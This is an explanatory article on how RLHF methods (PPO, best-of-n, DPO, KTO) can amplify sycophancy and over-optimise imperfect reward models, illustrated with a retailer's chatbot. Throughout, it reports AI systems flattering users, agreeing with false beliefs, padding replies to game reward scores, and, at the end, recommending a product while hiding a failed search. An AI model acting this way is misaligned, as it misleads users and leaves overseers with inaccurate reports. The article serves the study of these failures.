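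The 98% is also the result of running training to completion with a perfectly fitted reward model. Real runs stop earlier, and real replies mix flattery with many other qualities. The example shows the direction and possible size of the effect, but a developer would have to measure how much flattery a particular run produced.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts. One part, with weight α, rewards variety, and the other, with weight β, discourages replies that were unlikely under the starting model. With α = 1, the policy in the example would flatter 60% of the time even if β were 0.1. In their experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, the method produced more varied replies with less loss of quality than the usual method of making word choice more random. Quality still fell when they pushed for too much variety, and they got the best results with settings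 between the standard penalty and exact proportionality.

### Collecting again

After training, the retailer samples replies from the new policy and pays annotators to compare them, so that the reward model doesn't learn only from early comparisons, as the Pong agent's did. Llama 2 went through five rounds of RLHF, and Lambert expects leading models now go through many.

Repeating the process with new comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts what annotators prefer, but it doesn't correct the annotators' own bias towards flattery, and it may make that bias harder to spot. The starting model gave one flattering and one frank reply in half of all pairs. A policy that flatters 98% of the time gives one of each in about 3% of pairs. Most of the new comparisons are between two flattering replies, so they don't show whether annotators prefer flattery to frankness.

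The result also depends on which model the penalty measures distance from. If the retailer keeps using the starting model, a second round at β = 0.1 leaves flattery at 98%. If it uses the model from the first round, the odds of flattery grow 58-fold again and flattery reaches 99.97%. Lambert says that most developers use the model from before reinforcement learning as the reference, but that some use a later version.

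### PPO and best-of-n

The formula describes the optimum but not how to reach it. The classic method is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a version of which was used to train the original ChatGPT. The policy generates a new reply to a message, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the score. Another network, the value model, estimates what the result should be. PPO makes the reply's words more likely if the result is above the estimate and less likely if it is below. PPO also limits how much each update can change the probabilities, but many small updates can still add up to a large change in the policy.

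*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular successor, drops the value model. The policy generates several replies to the same message, and GRPO compares each reply's score with the group's average. If four replies score 1, 2, 2 and 3, training makes the reply that scored 3 more likely and the one that scored 1 less likely.

Neither method changes what the annotators like, but with either one, a single annotator's careless click does little damage because the reward model learns from thousands of choices. The retailer can also test the reward model before using it, for instance on pairs of flattering and frank replies. The greater danger is again that the policy, which keeps trying new replies throughout training, will find an unfamiliar kind that the reward model overrates.

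*Best-of-n sampling* leaves the policy unchanged, generates n replies and shows the customer the one the reward model scores highest. Chai's app used this method with four candidates. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats best-of-n and KL-penalised training as two ways of shifting probability towards high-scoring replies, where n controls the strength of the shift in the first and β in the second.

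Choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates has a strong effect even when n is small. Suppose that each candidate is equally likely to be flattering or frank, and that the reward model always scores the flattering reply higher. The customer then sees a frank reply only if all n candidates are frank, so flattery appears 75% of the time with two candidates, 94% with four and 98% with six. A 51–49 split among the annotators would give the same figures as a 60–40 split, provided that the reward model captured it, because the size of the lead doesn't affect which reply is chosen.

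However, best-of-n cannot make any reply more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the starting model flattered 1% of the time, choosing the best of six replies raises that to about 6%, compared with 37% at the optimum of KL-penalised training with β = 0.1. This cap also limits the harm from a reward model's errors. A retailer that finds a problem can switch off the selection and return to its old chatbot the same day. The drawback is that the chatbot must generate n replies to every message.

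A related method, *rejection sampling*, trains the policy to imitate the candidate replies that the reward model scores highest. According to Lambert, developers commonly generate 10 to 30 or more candidates for each prompt. After training, customers wait for the model to generate only one reply, but the selection has changed the model itself, and the retailer can undo that only by going back to an earlier version.

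### Training directly on comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for the best policy for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

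loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on this loss. Each step raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. The developer needs a fixed set of comparisons and no fresh replies, so DPO is much simpler to run than PPO and takes much less compute. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

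DPO removes the risk that a policy will exploit errors in a separate reward model, but it makes the comparisons more important. Each update gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to the annotator. The policy has the most to learn from these pairs, but they are also likely to include those where the annotator clicked on the wrong reply. The retailer also has no separate reward model to examine before training starts.

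Another weakness of DPO is that its loss can improve even when both replies become less likely. For example, training might lower the probability of the chosen reply from 10% to 5% and that of the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%. The loss improves because the chosen reply is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to replies that nobody compared. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers both probabilities, and that researchers suspect this is one reason methods using fresh replies can outperform it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that the reward implied by DPO is unreliable for replies that the starting model rarely gave.

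DPO has the same optimum as KL-penalised training. If 60% of annotators prefer flattery and β is 0.1, both methods turn a model that flatters half the time into one that flatters 98% of the time.

### Learning from single thumbs

DPO needs pairs of replies, but a customer who taps a thumbs-up has seen only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) devised a method for feedback on single replies in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are more sensitive to losses.

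KTO measures how far training has raised a reply's probability with r = ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence, or how far the policy has moved on average. Each rated reply then has a value:

- λ₁ × σ(β(r − z)) if the reply got a thumbs-up;
- λ₂ × σ(β(z − r)) if it got a thumbs-down.

Training maximises the average value, so it raises the probability of approved replies and lowers the probability of the others. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ let a developer compensate when either thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are much rarer. Ethayarajh and colleagues split comparison datasets into individual good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples.

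KTO is less sensitive to some kinds of bad feedback. The curve σ is nearly flat at both ends, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that strongly contradicts what the policy has already learned has little influence. This helps if the rating was a mistake, but the policy may also learn little from a correct rating of a difficult case.

The method pushes even a mild preference to the extreme. Splitting the 100 comparisons into single examples gives the flattering reply 60 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. If s stands for σ(β(r − z)) and both weights are 1, the reply's average value is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), or 0.4 + 0.2s, which keeps rising as s approaches its maximum of 1. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of the flattering reply and, by the same arithmetic, lowering that of the frank one, whereas DPO stops when the flattering reply reaches 98%.

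A thumbs rating on a single reply also lacks a protection that comparisons provide. Both replies in a comparison answer the same message, so the customer's mood and the difficulty of her question affect them equally. A customer whose new machine has just flooded her kitchen may give any reply a thumbs-down, and KTO would then lower the probability of that reply even if it was good. Unrated replies are even harder to interpret. If the retailer counted them all as bad, it would be training against most of its chatbot's good advice.

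### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods are still in use in some form. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 keep the KL penalty. GRPO is especially popular for training on reasoning tasks. To train R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, DeepSeek used rejection sampling and then a final round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert says that companies use techniques related to best-of-n in the "Pro" tiers of their chatbots, where customers pay for extra computation. The makers of the leading commercial models have not published their full recipes, so outsiders don't know exactly how they combine these methods.

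DPO remains common because it needs little compute and is easy to run. Lambert recommends it as a starting point for most practitioners, although he reports that it performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. Researchers also still use KTO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code.

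The choice of algorithm may matter less than the feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a simplified PPO that trained only on stored replies, and replaced the learned rewards with +1 for every chosen reply and −1 for every rejected one. This method did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Lambert likewise considers the algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

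Lambert writes that in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods, a strong AI model now chooses the preferred reply. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models from 2025, went further by taking the "chosen" replies from a 32-billion-parameter model and the "rejected" ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, on the theory that the difference between the two matters most.

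## When the score keeps rising and quality falls

The retailer's chatbot came to flatter 98% of the time because most annotators preferred flattery and the reward model predicted this correctly. Training can also go wrong when the annotators judge well but the reward model mispredicts their judgements. Suppose they prefer replies that compare noise, running costs and repair records. Such replies tend to be long and full of bullet points, so the reward model learns to give long, bulleted replies high scores. This helps at first, because longer replies tell customers more. Then the chatbot starts to pad its replies, and the scores keep rising. The annotators would mark the padded replies down, but they haven't been shown any. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, which means training so hard on a proxy that the proxy rises while the thing it stands for falls.

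### A model in place of the raters

To see when quality starts to fall, researchers need a huge number of human judgments of the policy at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold model scored the results but played no part in the optimisation.

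The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score then closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues found the curves by trying several shapes, which can produce a good fit by luck. But they chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less certain, and they say it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

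For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This example uses the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Candidates per message (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
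| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. With four candidates, the number Chai's app used, the retailer would get 64% of the maximum possible gain. It could never afford the 24 million candidates per message needed to erase that gain.

Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because its small updates add up. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL figure that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When they plotted gold score against the smaller model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

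### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in quality because, as with the star ratings, it only shrinks the improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause, and they mainly blame the reward model's errors on unfamiliar replies. For example, if longer replies are always better in the training data, the reward model may extend that pattern to replies far longer than any it was trained on. On this interpretation, noise lowers a, and errors on unfamiliar replies produce b.

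Larger reward models had a smaller b. In the illustration, halving b to 0.125 would double both the height of the peak and the distance to it. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 8,000 helped substantially, but going over the same 2,000 four times made no difference.

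Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model any faster than one with 1.2 billion. Both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the larger one gained less because it was better to begin with. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

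The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people, as one of the paper's examples shows. It uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten candidates, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which is correct and got a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. It scored this answer much higher than the sponge, but the gold score was −0.34, which is ordinary over-optimisation. Out of 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, and the gold model scored that at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though a person would have disagreed with both models. The experiment measures how far a small model's scores drift from a large model's, but real raters may differ from reward models in ways that two reward models do not differ from each other.

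### How much optimisation the data can bear

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

In this argument, the quality of each possible reply is a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so they can identify at most the best of 2M draws. That draw lies about √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above the average, a distance that grows very slowly with M. The KL budget, K, sets a separate limit of √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies.

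A developer should therefore increase the KL budget in step with ln M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one cannot add anything and gives the policy more room to exploit errors. If the retailer goes from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000, ln M rises from 9.2 to 11.5, which justifies about 2.3 more nats and raises the achievable gain by only 12%. This simple version assumes that every compared reply is relevant to every customer message. In the full model, only a fraction p is relevant, so pM replaces M.

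Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because ln M did almost as well, the experiment is better evidence that returns diminish steeply than that they follow the exact formula. The advantage of √(ln M) over ln M was clearer with the larger reward models. The pattern also held, with a looser fit, when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

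The researchers found each peak using the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. They also have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy. Instead of training one, they reweighted a fixed pool of replies using the formula for the best KL-penalised policy.

### What reward models mistake for quality

A reward model can learn to favor any feature that accompanies good answers, and sometimes one that doesn't. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so there was no sign in the comparisons that people liked lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. In their experiment on summaries, people did choose slightly longer ones on average, and training doubled the length.

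Developers have known about the bias towards length for years, and some have overcorrected it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The test used school mathematics problems with short correct answers averaging 171 words, incorrect answers averaging 184 and padded correct answers averaging 477. The oldest model did no better than chance at telling short correct answers from incorrect ones, but often chose correctly when the correct answer was padded, evidently because it rewarded length. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and these models were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was long.

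A confident tone also raised scores. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer had this phrase and the incorrect one did not, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were incorrect, all five models tended to score the confident one higher, although the hedged one would do less harm to someone relying on it. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

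All five models were also sensitive to the order of answer options, and they gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for individual models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. The retailer could have this problem if its reward model gave higher scores to replies that resembled those of the model it was built from.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove such biases without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. For hedging, they took the difference between the average list for hedged answers and the average list for direct ones, then removed that component from every answer's list before the model scored it. This method reduced the biases from length and hedging in every model, and the bias from answer order in some. With all three corrections applied, average accuracy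 on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the setting closest to real use, where reward models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the length correction raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method failed on agreement with the user. The models gave too much credit to answers that repeated a user's mistake, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing the component for agreement also made them less likely to choose the correct answer when the user had suggested it.

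### Fixing one bias and feeding another

Even a correction that works can shift the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter chatbot with a penalty on length. With the strongest penalty, its average response shrank from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170, as intended. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the loss.

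A likely reason is that a policy penalized for length can shorten its answers by dropping hedges such as "I'm not sure". The reward model also tends to score answers higher without them. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the length penalty had worked.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this blind spot is general. No score computed from a fixed set of stored responses can always distinguish a real fix from one that moves the bias elsewhere, however large the set is and even if the true quality of each response is known. The outcome also depends on which replies the starting policy tends to produce. The remedy is to optimise a policy against the corrected reward model and track several features of what it writes. The researchers suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling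 people what they want to hear). They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found none with enough reported information to establish success. The two papers share several researchers, including both lead authors, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Stopping earlier, or staying closer

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality peaks. In the worked example, stopping slightly early loses little of the gain because the quality curve is flat near the top. Stopping at d = 1.5 instead of 2 loses only 6% of the gain, and stopping at d = 1 loses 25%. The peak is hard to find because the reward model's score keeps rising past it. To find it, the retailer would have to save copies of the chatbot throughout training and pay people to compare them.

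A stronger KL penalty has much the same effect on quality as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score without measurably improving the gold score. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among annotators. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and this held back the policy's improvement considerably. The penalty does not distinguish between replies that exploit an error in the reward model and unusual replies that are really better.

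### Asking several reward models

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models overrate a padded reply and the fifth does not, using the lowest score avoids rewarding the policy for the padding.

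With best-of-n on up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles performed about 30% better than a typical single model when the labels were clean, and about 75% better when a quarter of the labels were wrong. This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the single models had already passed their peaks at that number of candidates. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, a twentieth of what a single model needed, with no notable loss of performance.

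Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using comparisons made by people rather than by a gold model. They trained some ensembles whose members shared their initial training on text, and others whose members each went through it separately. In their test on summaries, they used a larger reward model to compare the best-of-n choices with the starting policy's output.

| Reward model used to choose the summary | Share that beat the starting policy |
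|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared initial training | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate initial training | 90% |

Training each ensemble member separately from the start takes a lot of compute, and even those ensembles did not stop models from overusing lists or doubling the length of their summaries. All five members scored these features highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, every member favoured short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because summaries with fewer claims contain fewer errors.

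### Fresh comparisons

Collecting comparisons again after each round of training, as the developers of Llama 2 did, lets annotators see the padding and reject it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. If a developer divides a total distance d among k rounds, the predicted gain from reinforcement learning is

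d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

The extra term, b d ln k, appears because each round starts again on the steep early part of the curve. It does not correct random error, which lowers a.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, but for most methods the gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The improvement was smaller than the formula would predict if its assumptions held indefinitely. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was also safer than continuing from the last version, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. However, restarting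 loses some progress, and pooling the comparisons means each new reward model takes more compute to train.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) warns that a model's own outputs can skew the preference data used to learn its reward, so new comparisons are not independent evidence either.

### What developers see

In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical run that looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, even as scores on other tests peak and then decline. He distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns high rewards on new prompts too, so measuring the reward on held-out prompts does not expose the fault.

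A better check uses a second reward model. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. A widening gap between the two scores shows that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models had the same initial training on text, so the gap probably understates the problem.

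The fault is often visible in the replies. Lambert lists stock phrases, repetition, needless hedging and excessive apology, and in an extreme case the word "Javascript" over and over. Subtler damage appears only when developers test skills that the reward model does not cover. The developers of Olmo 3 passed over the versions that scored highest on chat tests with an AI judge and released one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning. Such chat tests can have the same weaknesses as reward models. In 2024, a seven-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 on one of them, AlpacaEval, but it was not better in real use. The organisers added a correction for the length of replies.

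### Errors that the raters share

These remedies all bring the policy closer to what the raters would say, but none tests whether the raters are right. Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch between labels and what people want as a separate source of over-optimisation. Their experiment leaves it out because it treats the gold score as the truth.

If most of the retailer's annotators prefer flattery, all five reward models will learn that preference, and fresh comparisons will show the same preference. If the retailer compares saved copies of the chatbot, it will stop at the one the annotators like best, which may be the one that flatters most. A more accurate reward model could make the problem worse, because training could go further before the annotators noticed anything they disliked.

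## Raters who prefer agreement or cannot check the answer

A reward model that predicts ratings perfectly is still a poor guide if the ratings are wrong. The retailer's annotators may favor replies that agree with the customer, or approve a bad reply because they can't tell it is bad. Suppose a customer writes that she wants the washing machine with the fastest spin because spinning gets clothes cleaner. In fact, a fast spin mainly removes water. One reply agrees with her and recommends that machine, while another corrects her. An annotator might choose the first because it is more pleasant, or because he shares her mistake.

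### What the preference data rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that they often deferred to users. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

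To find out whether human feedback was partly responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Any single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

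The team next collected 266 common misconceptions and compared three kinds of answer to a user who stated one. The first kind said only that the user was wrong, the second also explained why, and the third agreed persuasively. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates using a similar reward model.

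Crowd workers did better, tending to prefer an answer that corrected the misconception and explained the correction over one that agreed with it, but they did so less consistently as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to somebody else's mistake and could not look anything up, so their errors suggest trouble recognizing that a persuasive argument was wrong more than a wish to hear agreement.

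Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured decreased. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two forms increased, although the model was already sycophantic when it began.

### When training makes agreement more common

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains how the same process can push sycophancy in either direction. Let A(y) be 1 if a reply y endorses the customer's false belief and 0 if it corrects her. As before, the best policy with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the starting model's replies. The rate of agreement after training is therefore the starting model's average of A × e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the original rate gives

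change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z.

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Here it is calculated over the model's replies before training. Training increases agreement exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies have a larger average weight e^(r/β) than its corrections.

With light training, meaning a large β, the weight is close to 1 + r/β, and the test becomes a comparison of two averages:

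average r over agreeing replies > average r over corrections.

This is the mean-gap condition. It can wrongly predict the effect of stronger training, because the exponential gives a few very high-scoring replies a lot of weight. Suppose the starting model agrees with the customer about spin speed half the time, and every correction scores 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, while one in ten is unusually charming and scores 2. Agreeing replies average 0.2, so light training makes agreement less frequent.

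| β | Share of replies that agree with the customer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

A retailer that tested only a lightly trained version would conclude that its reward discouraged sycophancy.

The paper attributes the gap between the two averages to the annotators. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction can create it. Let P be the share of annotators who choose the agreeing reply in such a pair. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over these pairs is positive. Agreement can therefore win most of the votes and still have the lower average reward. Suppose it wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the correction is superb. Agreement then wins 54% of all votes, but the average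 is about −0.09, so light training would favour correction.

The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, which may be why sycophancy can fall overall during training despite the annotators' bias towards agreement.

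The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief. If m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies and m₀ the average over corrections, the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

In the example at β = 0.5, m₁ is 6.36 and m₀ is 2.72, so λ is about 0.42. Subtracting λ lowers agreement from 70% to the original 50%. The paper proves that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce.

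The paper proves a theorem about this penalty but does not train a model with it, so the fix has not yet been demonstrated. It cites earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty does not remove sycophancy already present in the starting model. Penalising all agreement would not work, because users are often right, so the penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief. This means someone or something must already know that the belief is false.

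The paper also conjectures that people who rate replies to their own messages reward sycophancy more than independent annotators do, because those people hold the beliefs expressed in the messages. If so, the retailer's customers would be worse judges of the spin-speed reply than its annotators, even though the customers know better what they want.

### Where sycophancy enters training

If the starting model is already sycophantic, better raters can remove only part of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) for sycophancy, using versions their developers had released from each stage of training. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer on mathematics or medicine when a user argues against it. The second measures how often the model sides with the user's opinion when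 given two options, so 50% is neutral. The third averages several measures of social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Initial training on text | After imitating examples | After preference training | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
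| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

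Preference training with DPO or a similar method raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after training to imitate examples as they were at release. Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences are not the main cause.

They also looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each set of training examples activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most came from the imitation stage, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But comparing these counts assumes that one example to imitate has as much effect as one comparison, which may not be true. In the comparisons, the chosen responses activated the pattern more than the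 rejected ones, as one would expect if raters favour agreement.

Human preferences could also have influenced the three models earlier, because many of the examples they imitated came from leading chatbots that had gone through preference training. A model trained without human ratings may still learn raters' preference for agreement by imitating a chatbot that was trained on such ratings.

Other researchers disagree about where sycophancy starts, partly because they measure different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They measured both how far a user's claim moved the model's answer and how firmly the model held that answer beforehand. Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives the correct one a 73% chance. A claim that lowers its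 log-odds by 1.5 reduces this to 38%, so the answer flips. The same shift takes a model that starts at 95% down to 81%, so it keeps its answer. Counting only flips would make the second model look less suggestible.

With this method, Yao and colleagues found that every model already deferred to claims in the question before fine-tuning, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Giving way in conversation mostly appeared after fine-tuning. When a user objected without offering a reason or another answer, models that had not been fine-tuned largely kept their answers, while every fine-tuned version gave way more often. When the user named another answer, most fine-tuned models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as weakly held ones.

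This seems to conflict with the table, where models abandon many correct answers before any fine-tuning. But in that test, users' objections escalated to detailed arguments and citations, and models without fine-tuning are poorly suited to conversation. In both studies, models acquire some sycophancy before they are trained on human ratings.

These measurements are recent but cover only small models. The makers of the leading commercial chatbots do not release versions from each training stage, so outsiders can test only the finished product. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites 2025 research that still found sycophancy in frontier systems. The social test also counts validation as a fault, though someone who asks for comfort may reasonably want it.

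### Rewarding what the rater can see

Raters who don't prefer agreement can still reward a bad reply if they can't see the evidence against it. The retailer's annotators read the chatbot's recommendation but not the pages it consulted. If a search for repair records fails, the chatbot can report the failure or recommend a machine anyway, and the recommendation may look more helpful to them.

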